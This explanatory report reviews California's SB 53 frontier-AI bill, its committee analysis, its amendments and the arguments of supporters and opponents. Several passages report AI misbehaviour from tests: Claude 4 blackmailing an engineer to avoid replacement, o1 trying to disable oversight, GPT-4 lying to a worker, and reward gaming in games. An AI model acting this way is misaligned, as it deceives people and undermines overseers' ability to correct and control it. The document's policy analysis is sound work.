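# The California Assembly Privacy Committee's 2025 Analysis of SB 53, the Frontier AI Transparency Bill

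## What was SB 53, and why did the committee analyse it?

SB 53 is a California law that requires developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or to more than $1 billion in damage. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September. Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill by Wiener, SB 1047, a year earlier.

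A California bill normally passes through one or more committees before the full Assembly or Senate votes on it, and committee staff write an analysis for the legislators before each hearing. The Assembly referred SB 53 to its Judiciary Committee and to its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chaired. John Bennett, a staff member, prepared a 53-page analysis for the privacy committee's hearing on 16 July 2025 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). It was the first committee analysis to cover the bill's transparency rules, which Wiener had added eight days before the hearing.

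### Foundation models and the compute threshold

The bill concerns foundation models. Under its definition, these are AI models that learn from broad data, are meant to produce general rather than specialised output, and can be adapted to many different tasks. This covers the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but not a system that learns from Netflix users' viewing habits to recommend programmes.

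Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. Bennett's examples in the July analysis include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. His opening synopsis treats "frontier model" and "foundation model" as synonyms, but a later comment distinguishes them. Of the two terms, the July bill defined only "foundation model". It applied a computing threshold to companies, so a "large developer" was anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. In the final text, the same threshold defines a frontier model, according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The change matters for smaller models because, under the July wording, a company that had crossed the threshold once also had duties for its lesser foundation models, unless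 it explained in its published safety protocol why they posed no material catastrophic risk.

An operation here is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and the threshold of 10^26 counts all the operations used in training. A data centre performing 10^19 operations per second would take about 116 days to reach it. At one point in the July analysis, Bennett mistakenly describes large developers as those with access to 10^26 operations "per second", which would mean their machines could reach the threshold in one second. The bill's own wording, which Bennett reproduces later in the document, refers to a quantity of computing power used in training. One of the committee's amendments also adds the computing used for later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, which makes sense only if the threshold is a total.

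Legislators use computing power as a stand-in for danger because AI has advanced largely by using more of it in training. The European Union's AI Act does the same, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's. People already disagreed about how well computing power indicates danger when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to Bennett's July analysis, the bill would have regulated what developers did as well as what they disclosed. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol that included cybersecurity safeguards, reasonable measures against critical harm and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm and make reasonable efforts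 to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and updated the range of models covered.

The bill would also have required operators of computing clusters to evaluate whether their customers meant to train a covered model. If a model caused death, bodily harm or certain other damage, its developer would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

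In the veto message that Bennett quotes, Newsom argued that a law confined to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also said the bill was not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He nonetheless agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, wrote that safety protocols must be adopted, and allowed that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did not act.

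SB 53 responded to the demand for evidence by following an expert report, but it did much less to address the objection about scope, since it too applied only to developers of very large models. Some of the evidence in the July analysis supports Newsom on this point. Bennett recounts how researchers in 2022 altered an AI system built to design new drugs so that it rewarded toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. SB 53 does not cover specialised tools of this kind. Other examples are closer to what it covers. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students without specialised training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, along with methods for making them. In a test by Anthropic, its Claude 4 model was told that it would soon be replaced and blackmailed the engineer responsible. Bennett notes that these behaviours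 appeared in research settings and that experts disagree considerably about the danger from rogue or deceptive AI.

### The Working Group and its report

In September 2024 Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the College of Computing, Data Science, and Society at the University of California, Berkeley. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group released a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. The report takes no position on any particular bill.

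Its reasoning starts from what the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be too late to prevent harm. Bommasani and colleagues propose easing the dilemma with policies that produce evidence, and most of their recommendations follow from this.

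The first of these is public disclosure. The report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models once in use. Bommasani and colleagues want more disclosure in all three areas, as well as on security and testing before release. They cite the history of tobacco and oil companies, whose internal research confirmed harms that the companies publicly described as uncertain. They add that AI companies do not necessarily share those motives, and that many already publish safety frameworks.

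However, a developer can disclose only what it knows. Bommasani and colleagues therefore call for assessment by third parties, who are more numerous and varied than a company's own testers and have no commercial tie to it. The specific reform they discuss at most length is a legal safe harbour for independent researchers, who can face bans or legal action under companies' terms of service. A compulsory annual audit, which the committee later derived from the same pages, is a quite different measure.

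The report identifies a gap in whistleblower law. Many protections cover only employees who report a violation of law, but a company could violate its own safety policy by releasing a model, and put the public at real risk, without breaking any law. Legislators might therefore protect a wider range of good-faith reports. They would also have to decide whether to include contractors. Including them would strengthen accountability but place a greater burden on companies.

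For harms that appear after release, Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system like those for aircraft incidents and vaccine side effects. Developers would be required to report, and users could do so voluntarily. They would start with a narrow list of reportable events, so that trivial cases do not obscure important ones, and have the state revise it as reports come in. They concede that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory.

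Bommasani and colleagues' advice on thresholds is the hardest to reconcile with SB 53. Computing power is a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training begins and fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it. But it predicts risk poorly because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, and efficiency gains quickly make any fixed number obsolete. The researchers conclude that legislators should not use it alone, and that it may work best as an easily applied first filter. They are also wary of the usual measures of company size, because a small firm, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build an influential and risky model. They want any law that sets a threshold to include a way to change both the number and the measure itself.

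### The rewrite of 8 July

When the Working Group's report appeared, SB 53 was a much smaller bill. In April, the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) had written that one of its two parts protected employees of large AI developers who reported serious risks, or false statements about how their employer managed those risks. The bill then defined a "developer" as anyone who had trained a foundation model with computing power costing at least $100 million.

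The other part set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. To show why universities needed one, the committee's staff quoted a Washington Post article reporting that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 of the specialised chips that AI models run on, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. The consortium would dissolve after producing its plan, and would do this work only if the legislature funded it. The committee received no timely opposition to the bill.

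The full Senate passed this smaller bill 37–0 on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it 12–0 on 1 July. On 8 July, Wiener's amendments added the transparency regime, which required developers to publish safety protocols, release a report with each new model, and tell the state attorney general about serious incidents. Both votes came before these provisions existed, so they don't measure support for the transparency regime. Bennett cites both unanimous votes in the July analysis without mentioning the timing.

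Assembly procedure allowed such a quick change. According to the California State Assembly's *Glossary*, a bill's author can submit author's amendments before a hearing with the committee chair's signature, and the house can adopt them without a committee hearing or recommendation. The hearing on 16 July was therefore the first at which a committee took up the new provisions.

Wiener announced the rewrite on 9 July in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). He presented it as turning the Working Group's principles and voluntary promises by leading developers into binding law. He also called the bill "a work in progress". The timing was partly due to a recent 99–1 vote in the US Senate to strip from a federal budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Unlike SB 1047, the new SB 53 had no state board, no required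 shutdown capability and no ban on releasing dangerous models.

### How to read the committee's analysis

California has no fixed method for bill analyses, and their quality varies between committees, as the California Globe notes. Some only restate a bill's provisions. Bennett's also argues for the independent audits that the committee wanted to add, comparing letting developers assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams. The committee's chair, Bauer-Kahan, had an established interest in AI auditing. Two of the three other bills on the subject that Bennett mentions were her own.

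The July analysis also describes two versions of SB 53 that are easy to confuse. The "bill in print" is the text of 8 July, which Bennett summarises in 44 numbered points under the heading "This bill" and discusses in most of his comments. His eighth comment describes changes that Wiener had agreed to make, usually with the words "the author has agreed to amend", and a marked-up text of the bill follows. The amendments lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50, and filled in the size of the penalties, which the bill in print had left blank. In copies of the mark-up that have lost their formatting, deleted and inserted words run together, so "100 50 people" means that 50 replaces 100.

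The amendments were still proposals when Bennett wrote the analysis. Only the full Assembly or Senate can amend a bill. However, the houses nearly always adopt a committee's recommendations, according to a guide to the process from CALBO, an association of California building officials.

The committee heard SB 53 again on 11 September because the Assembly had substantially amended it since July, as Bauer-Kahan explained in CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The amendments narrowed the bill and removed provisions including the independent audits.

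## What would the July bill have required, and what did the committee add?

The 8 July bill let each large developer decide how to manage catastrophic risk, but required it to publish its plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. In his July analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Bennett calls this a "light-touch approach" and matches most of the duties to passages in the Working Group report, though some match more closely than others.

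### Which risks the bill covered

The bill counted a risk as catastrophic if it was foreseeable and material, and if a large developer might contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by building, storing, using or releasing a foundation model. Bennett's synopsis mentions only deaths, but serious injuries counted equally. The harm had to arise from a single incident, scheme or course of conduct, and it had to involve one of four "dangerous capabilities":

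- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- conducting or assisting in a cyberattack;
- acting, with limited human intervention, in a way that would amount to extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony if a person did it;
- evading the control of the developer or user.

A cyberattack that cost a company $5 million would therefore not count, no matter how much a model had helped, but one that caused $2 billion in damage could.

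Bennett bases this definition on the Working Group's advice to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older technology. He writes that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could combine that information and guide the person through making a new one. However, the definition itself did not require this comparison. A model could have met it by assisting in a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, even if existing software could have helped just as much.

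### What developers had to publish

The July bill would have required each large developer to write, implement and publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe "in specific detail" how the developer tested for catastrophic risk, what it did to reduce the risk and how it judged whether those measures worked. It also had to cover the use of outside assessors, the plan for responding to a critical safety incident, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy a model). A developer that made a material change to its protocol had 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

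According to the Working Group passage Bennett cites here, people can understand how a developer manages risk only if they can see the risks, the measures against them and how the two relate. The bill would have required developers to disclose that information, but it set no standard for what an acceptable protocol would contain. A developer that used no outside assessors could have complied by saying so.

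The second document was the transparency report, due whenever a developer released a new or substantially modified model. The developer had to report the results of the risk assessments, including any by outside contractors, and state how much access those contractors had and what limits it placed on them. If releasing the model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer had to explain why it was releasing it anyway. SB 1047 would have prohibited such a release if the risk was unreasonable.

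Bennett links the transparency report to the Working Group's example of the tobacco industry. Developers already publish similar documents, called model cards, but these vary so much in depth that they can give a false impression of which models are safer.

Developers also had to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, since a model may be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. Here Bennett relies on a passage by Bommasani and colleagues about deceptive behaviour in tests. In one test, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable the oversight mechanism 5% of the time when testers gave it reason to expect a shutdown if it pursued its goal. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that any of these results shows an immediate risk, but they point out that biosecurity rules already govern research inside laboratories, whether or not anyone releases the product. The bill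 let each developer set its own reporting schedule, however long.

Developers could redact any of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they had to describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. The bill also prohibited materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Incident reports, scope, whistleblowers and CalCompute

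The bill listed four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that had come to pass;
- loss of control over a model that caused death, injury or damage;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring.

Deception counted as an incident only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it, so o1's behaviour in the test above would not have qualified. Developers had to report an incident to the attorney general within 15 days of discovering it, and the attorney general had to review the report. Members of the public could also send reports, but the attorney general could ignore those. Bennett takes this mix of compulsory and voluntary reports directly from the Working Group.

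From 2027, the bill would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation and replace the compute threshold with another measure, such as a model's capabilities. Bennett writes at one point that the attorney general would have to update the definition, but the bill only permitted it. This provision followed the Working Group's call for thresholds that the state can change. The bill also drew on Bommasani and colleagues' criteria for choosing a threshold, which include how early a company can know whether it exceeds the threshold and whether outsiders can check.

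MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the provision as giving the attorney general "a ton of power over AI model developers". But the attorney general could not add developers that had fewer resources or were significantly behind the frontier, even after finding that they posed a substantial catastrophic risk. In that case, the attorney general had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law.

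The whistleblower provisions covered anyone with reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk or that it had broken the bill's transparency rules. This was close to the wider protection the Working Group had suggested. The bill also treated contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on catastrophic risk, which settled a question the group had left open. Developers had to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who used it. If an employee showed in court that a report had contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

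Bennett cites a Working Group recommendation for every major part of the bill except CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. He argues that universities usually study how to use new technologies safely, but cannot keep up with the AI frontier without far more computing power. A 14-member consortium of academics, labour representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts was to produce a plan for the cluster by 1 January 2027. The state agency responsible estimated that the planning would cost $2.5 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025).

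### The committee's amendments

Wiener accepted the committee's amendments in his opening remarks on 16 July, according to CalMatters' transcript, and the version of the bill dated 17 July included them. Bennett's synopsis lists seven changes.

The first concerned capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer considers a model dangerous enough to need further safeguards. Bennett objects that the bill as printed covered developers' tests and safeguards but not these thresholds, which were already common in the industry. Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks and that a revised version might reach the critical level within months. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

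The amendments required a developer's protocol to state its thresholds, how the developer would test models against them and what it would do if a model reached one. Each transparency report had to disclose whether the model had reached a threshold. The first time a model did, the developer also had to notify the attorney general, as with any other critical safety incident. Bennett argues that outside experts could then test models against the same thresholds and check the developer's claims.

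Under the amended bill, developers would still have chosen the thresholds themselves, so a cautious company with low thresholds might have had more to report than a careless company with high ones. Uncertain results would also have been hard to classify, because whether a model had reached a threshold would have depended on how the developer had worded its own protocol. Bommasani and colleagues recount, for example, that Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

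A related amendment required developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model that they owned and controlled. Bennett gives little specific reason for it beyond greater transparency. He focuses more on distinguishing it from SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The amendment did not cover copies of open-weight models held by others, since the developer cannot shut those down.

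The revenue test narrowed the bill, because a developer now counted as large only if it had annual revenue above $100 million as well as a model above the compute threshold. Bennett cites the Working Group's view that computing power works best as a first filter, and notes that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same revenue figure in its own transparency proposal. He wanted the test to spare smaller start-ups. The amendments also deleted a proposed finding that the compute threshold by itself captured only highly resourced developers.

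Revenue is no better than computing power as a measure of danger. A start-up that had raised $1 billion from investors and trained a very capable model would have had no duties under the bill until its revenue passed $100 million. The Working Group wanted the first filter to identify companies that might deserve closer scrutiny, but a revenue test does not provide that scrutiny.

Two amendments dealt with incident reports. Bennett questions whether reporting within 15 days was fast enough, and whether the attorney general was the right official to respond to an emergency. The amended bill therefore gave developers at most 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority if an incident posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that this authority might be the police or public health officials, depending on the danger. Developers still had 15 days to send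 the full report to the attorney general.

Bennett's example of an emergency is a developer discovering that its model had helped someone develop a bioweapon, but this may not have triggered the duty. If the weapon had not yet harmed anyone, the discovery would clearly have fit the bill's list of incidents only if it also showed that the model had reached one of the developer's thresholds for the first time.

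The other amendment required the attorney general to summarize incident and whistleblower reports each year from 2027, without names. Bennett argues that without these summaries, only the attorney general would see the reports, and other officials might overlook serious risks. He cites the Working Group's point that combined incident data help government and industry learn. Although he describes the summaries as public, the amended text only requires the attorney general to send them to the legislature and the governor. It also exempts the underlying reports from California's public records law.

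The reduction from 100 people to 50 in the definition of catastrophic risk appears only in the marked-up text, and Bennett gives no reason for it. The change was substantive because the protocol, the transparency report and the whistleblower protections all depended on that definition. Bennett also does not discuss a change that would have required developers to explain their decision to release each model covered by the transparency report, not just those that posed a catastrophic risk. The original wording would probably have produced few explanations, since it applied only if a developer accepted that its own product posed such a risk.

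### Penalties

The amendments set the fines based on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe. The examples in this table are invented.

| Violation | Maximum penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, without such a risk | $10,000, with 30 days to cure a first violation after notice from the attorney general | A developer miscounts the days and publishes its revised protocol a week late. |
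| Knowing, without such a risk; or unknowing, with such a risk | $100,000 | A developer deliberately omits from a transparency report that it barred an outside tester from publishing, although the model is harmless. |
| Knowing, with such a risk | $1 million for a first violation and $10 million for each later one | A developer learns that thieves have copied a model's weights and are about to use it against hospital networks, but conceals the theft. |

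Only the attorney general could sue. Every large developer would have had annual revenue above $100 million, so even the $1 million penalty would have been less than 1% of a year's revenue. The state Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to enforce the bill, and could not do so without extra funding, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations.

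### The case for audits

The remaining amendment required every large developer to hire an independent auditor at least once a year, beginning in 2030. Bennett gives it more space than any other. He starts from the Working Group's principle of "trust but verify", which holds that the public can rely on a company's disclosures only if someone else checks them. The group's main historical example is the energy industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

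Bennett repeats the group's point that developers can disclose only what they know. He also cites its argument that verified disclosures change how companies compete, because customers and officials can see which ones cut corners. He concludes that the bill could not achieve its aims if developers were the only judges of their own compliance.

The main objection Bennett considers is practical. Commenters on the Working Group's draft had warned that there were few qualified evaluators, no settled evaluation standards and many obstacles to getting access to models. Bennett accepts that the market for auditors was immature but does not think the state should wait for it to mature by itself, or for a catastrophe to prove that audits are needed. He argues that governments can properly encourage a market that serves the public when ordinary demand is too weak to create one. A legal requirement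 would create demand for auditors, and the 2030 start date would give the industry about four years to prepare.

This addresses the objection about numbers better than the one about standards, since four years would not guarantee that anyone had worked out how to measure the risks. The audit in the amended text was modest enough to avoid much of that difficulty. An auditor had to assess whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to determine compliance. Bennett writes of auditors evaluating whether developers use appropriate methods, but the text did not require auditors to judge whether the protocol was any good. A company that followed a weak but clear protocol could have passed every year. The auditor would have sent the attorney general only a high-level summary, and faced a fine of up to $10,000 for a violation.

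The Working Group's evidence also supports this kind of audit less directly than Bennett suggests. Bommasani and colleagues value third-party evaluators partly for their independence, whereas the developer would have chosen and paid its auditor under the amended bill. They do mention third-party auditing among the lessons of their historical cases. But Bennett overstates their report when he says they thought early audits could have changed the course of the climate crisis. In the passage he quotes, they claim only that better outside assessment could have helped policymakers make more thoughtful decisions.

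### Comparison with New York's RAISE Act

Bennett also cited New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in support of audits. The state legislature had recently passed the bill, and it was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. Like SB 53, it required safety protocols and incident reports from large developers. According to Bennett, it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Only SB 53 required a transparency report for each new model and let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered. Bennett called New York's independent audits "arguably the most significant difference" and treated the RAISE Act's passage as a sign of their importance.

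However, the version that passed did not require audits. Bennett's footnote links to an earlier version, known as print A. The text of print A published by the New York State Senate matches his description. It requires an independent audit every year and fines developers up to $10,000 per employee for retaliating against whistleblowers. Print B, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), contains neither provision. The state's Senate passed print B, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), and Hochul signed it in December. CalMatters' transcript shows that Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce corrected the point about audits at the July hearing.

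The error matters because New York's experience supports the opposite conclusion. Its legislators had a draft that required annual audits and passed a bill without them. Bennett's comparison also omits a probably larger difference between the two states' bills. Both versions of the RAISE Act prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even with the committee's amendments, SB 53 would have required a developer in that position only to publish its reasons.

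## Who supported and opposed the bill, and how strong were their arguments?

The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 40 entries in support of SB 53 and six against. Two groups opposed the bill outright: Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Four others registered as "oppose unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition if Wiener made certain changes. These were the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Insights Association and TechNet.

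The supporters were more varied, and included AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research, the service workers' union SEIU California, Common Sense Media, Oakland Privacy and a few small companies. The University of California also supported the bill, which would have placed CalCompute at the university if possible. The bill's sponsors, which in California can be groups outside the legislature that promote a bill, were the youth-led association Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The total of 40 is a rough guide at best, because Encode is listed under three names and a university laboratory counts as much as a union.

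By September the register had grown to 56 supporters and five outright opponents, with the same four groups opposed unless amended. All the July supporters remained, and the 16 new ones included Anthropic, the California Federation of Labor Unions and several parents' and youth groups. Anthropic is the only major AI developer on either list, so trade associations made the industry's case against the bill. In its July letter, CalChamber acknowledged "competing viewpoints in industry". Before publicly backing the bill, Anthropic had given Wiener's office "technical assistance", his spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet.

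In the September analysis, Bennett warns that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. The warning applies to supporters as well as opponents. The analysis lists Oakland Privacy and The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, as supporters, but both later told the San Francisco Public Press that they regretted how far the final text had narrowed the whistleblower protections.

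### Was there enough evidence to legislate?

Bennett accepts that the evidence was stronger for some AI risks than for others. Deepfakes, biased systems and privacy violations had already caused harm, but researchers were still debating the risk that malicious users would cause mass harm or that people would lose control of a model. Supporters of SB 53 had to defend a law that dealt only with these less established risks. Bennett responds with the evidence dilemma, the problem that waiting for proof carries its own risk.

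Besides the weapons research and the blackmail test, the July analysis describes several cases of models behaving in unintended ways. A system trained to play a boat-racing game scored more points by driving in circles and crashing than by finishing the race. GPT-4 told a human worker that it was visually impaired to get help passing a test meant to block bots. Some models tried to hack their opponent when they were losing at chess. These cases show that models can deceive people or pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted, but not how likely a catastrophe is. Bennett wrote in July that Claude 4 had blackmailed an engineer during a test, but in September he softened this to say that it had "indicated an intent" to do so.

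Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would make companies prepare for hypothetical risks instead of "actual, demonstrable harms". It also feared that companies would be liable for what a model might enable, even if the model had done nothing wrong. Secure AI Project pointed out that developers themselves warn of serious risks. It quoted the Working Group's view that the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control is "unclear but growing", and argued that SB 53 would help gather more.

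Secure AI Project has the stronger argument, mainly because the bill required so little. Thin evidence is a much better reason not to ban a model than not to ask a company what it knows about the model's dangers. The fear of liability was also exaggerated. MultiState notes that, unlike SB 1047, the July bill did not make developers liable for the harm their models caused. Its penalties were for breaking the bill's own rules, for example by failing to publish a protocol.

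The evidence has since become stronger. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), says that once-hypothetical risks are now "serious, documented concerns". For example, models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The researchers expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. Both examples concern hacking, so they support the warnings about cyberattacks more than those about biological weapons, and neither meets SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. One of the researchers, Cuéllar, also has ties to the law's history through the Working Group, which he co-led, and has since joined Anthropic.

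Anthropic's case for the bill depended less on how likely a catastrophe is. It wrote that SB 53 would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, such as publishing safety frameworks, which suggests that the cost of complying would be low. Anthropic argued that a legal requirement would still be useful because competition could otherwise push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes as their models became more powerful. The argument is plausible, but it also suited Anthropic, which would have had less to change than a rival that disclosed less.

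### Should the law follow developer size or model risk?

CalChamber and its allies argued that SB 53 repeated the flaw Newsom had criticised in SB 1047. They said a small company could build a dangerous model and fall outside the law, while a large one would have to explain why its harmless models did not belong in its safety protocol. They gave the example of DeepSeek, as the Working Group had. Chamber of Progress also wanted a test based on a model's capabilities and uses.

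However, Chamber of Progress directed much of its criticism at a threshold that the July bill did not contain. In its letter, the group attacked "an arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but the 8 July text used 10^26 operations and mentioned no cost. That cost threshold was in the February text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and still in the March text that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in April.

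Chamber of Progress probably updated an old letter without removing this passage. The letter cites section numbers from the July bill but describes the threshold as deciding "eligibility for protections", which makes sense only for the earlier whistleblower bill. The committee's $100 million revenue test doesn't explain the error, since it concerned a company's income, not its spending on computing. The general complaint that computing power is a poor measure of danger still applied to the new threshold.

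Secure AI Project defended the threshold on grounds of cost, saying it would cover companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training and impose no burden on smaller ones. This explains why the bill spared small companies, but it does not show that their models are safe. According to the bill's own findings, such models might pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, and the state might then need another law.

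The Working Group's report gives CalChamber its best support. Bommasani and colleagues call general thresholds based on a developer's characteristics "generally undesirable", in a passage that the coalition quoted in September. Such thresholds could miss firms like DeepSeek and catch huge companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 largely avoided the second problem, because a supermarket chain with billions in revenue would have had no duties unless it also trained a model above the compute threshold. But the revenue test made it easier for small developers to escape those duties. In the July analysis, Bennett justifies that test without mentioning the group's warning about company size. The legislature later raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which took the bill further from the group's advice.

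The coalition overstated how much the final text left out. It wrote that the bill covered models above the compute threshold "only if" their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. According to the September analysis, smaller frontier developers still had to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. The whistleblower protections also applied to them. They were exempt from the more demanding duties, including publishing a safety framework.

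CalChamber also did not offer a workable alternative. A law based on capabilities needs an agreed way to measure them, and the field had no settled standards for this. The coalition suggested that the bill could anticipate future national or international benchmarks, but a company in 2025 could not have used those to determine whether the law applied to it, as it could with the compute threshold.

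The coalition wanted the law's scope to respond quickly to new evidence, but objected to letting the attorney general change it. It argued that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise and that such an important decision belonged to the legislature. It also suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might keep the scope more up to date, since the bill did not require the attorney general to act. These concerns are reasonable, but the scope would adapt more slowly if every change required a new law. The final text had the state's Department of Technology recommend changes and left the decision to the legislature.

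### Were the definitions too vague?

Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and complained that it covered models "materially likely" to cause harm. The definition does not use that phrase. It required a "foreseeable and material risk" of a specified number of deaths or amount of damage, and those figures are fairly precise. It was less clear how to judge whether a model posed such a risk, especially the risk of escaping its developer's control, for which the bill gave no technical criteria. Under the July bill, developers would mostly have made that judgement themselves and explained how they reached it.

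CalChamber made the more careful criticism that the bill used three overlapping terms, "catastrophic risk", "dangerous capability" and "critical safety incident", and the coalition asked Wiener to unify them. It also objected that the definition did not focus on marginal risk, even though ordinary software can already "assist in a cyberattack". Bennett writes that the high threshold for harm would limit the bill to "the most dire situations", but that does not answer the objection.

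The legislature accepted much of this criticism. The final text made dangerous capabilities part of the definition of catastrophic risk and excluded risk from information already publicly available in a similar form. It covered a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. CalChamber had also argued that counting harm from a "scheme or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident was contradictory. The wording was broad but not contradictory, and the final text counted only harm from a single incident.

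The coalition also called it infeasible for a developer to report incidents in models that others had modified and that it did not control. Many companies adapt a foundation model for their own products, and the original developer may not know what they do with it. But the 15-day reporting period began only when the developer discovered an incident, so it would not have broken the rule by failing to report one it didn't know about. It was less clear how much responsibility a developer had for a heavily modified copy once it did learn of an incident. CalChamber was still asking for an explicit exemption in September.

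### Would disclosure help attackers and competitors?

The July version of the bill required developers to describe their cybersecurity practices "in specific detail". CalChamber compared this to a bank publishing the locations of its cameras, its guards' procedures and how often it empties the vault. CalChamber also quoted the Working Group's advice that companies can safely publish general information about risks but should be careful with specific vulnerabilities.

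The comparison leaves out that the bill let developers redact information to protect cybersecurity and trade secrets. Chamber of Progress objected that even describing the redactions could give away sensitive information. But the bill required a description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a developer could keep it vague where necessary. CalChamber wanted to extend redactions to any other "confidential or proprietary information". A company could apply that label to almost any internal document, including the test results that the bill was meant to make public.

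CalChamber also worried that a detailed protocol would commit a developer to outdated safety measures. But a developer could change its protocol first and publish the new version afterwards, so the requirement added some paperwork but did not stop a company from adopting a better safeguard.

The legislature made the disclosures less detailed anyway. Under the final text, large frontier developers would describe their general approach and publish summaries of their risk assessments. They could put the transparency report in a model card, as CalChamber had requested. They would send summaries of their assessments of internal use confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of publishing them. CalChamber then objected that hackers or foreign governments might steal these summaries from the state. Theft is a real danger, and the final text required the office to restrict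 access to staff who needed the information. But the coalition supported its objection with the same Working Group passage, which is about what companies should make public.

### Who needed whistleblower protection?

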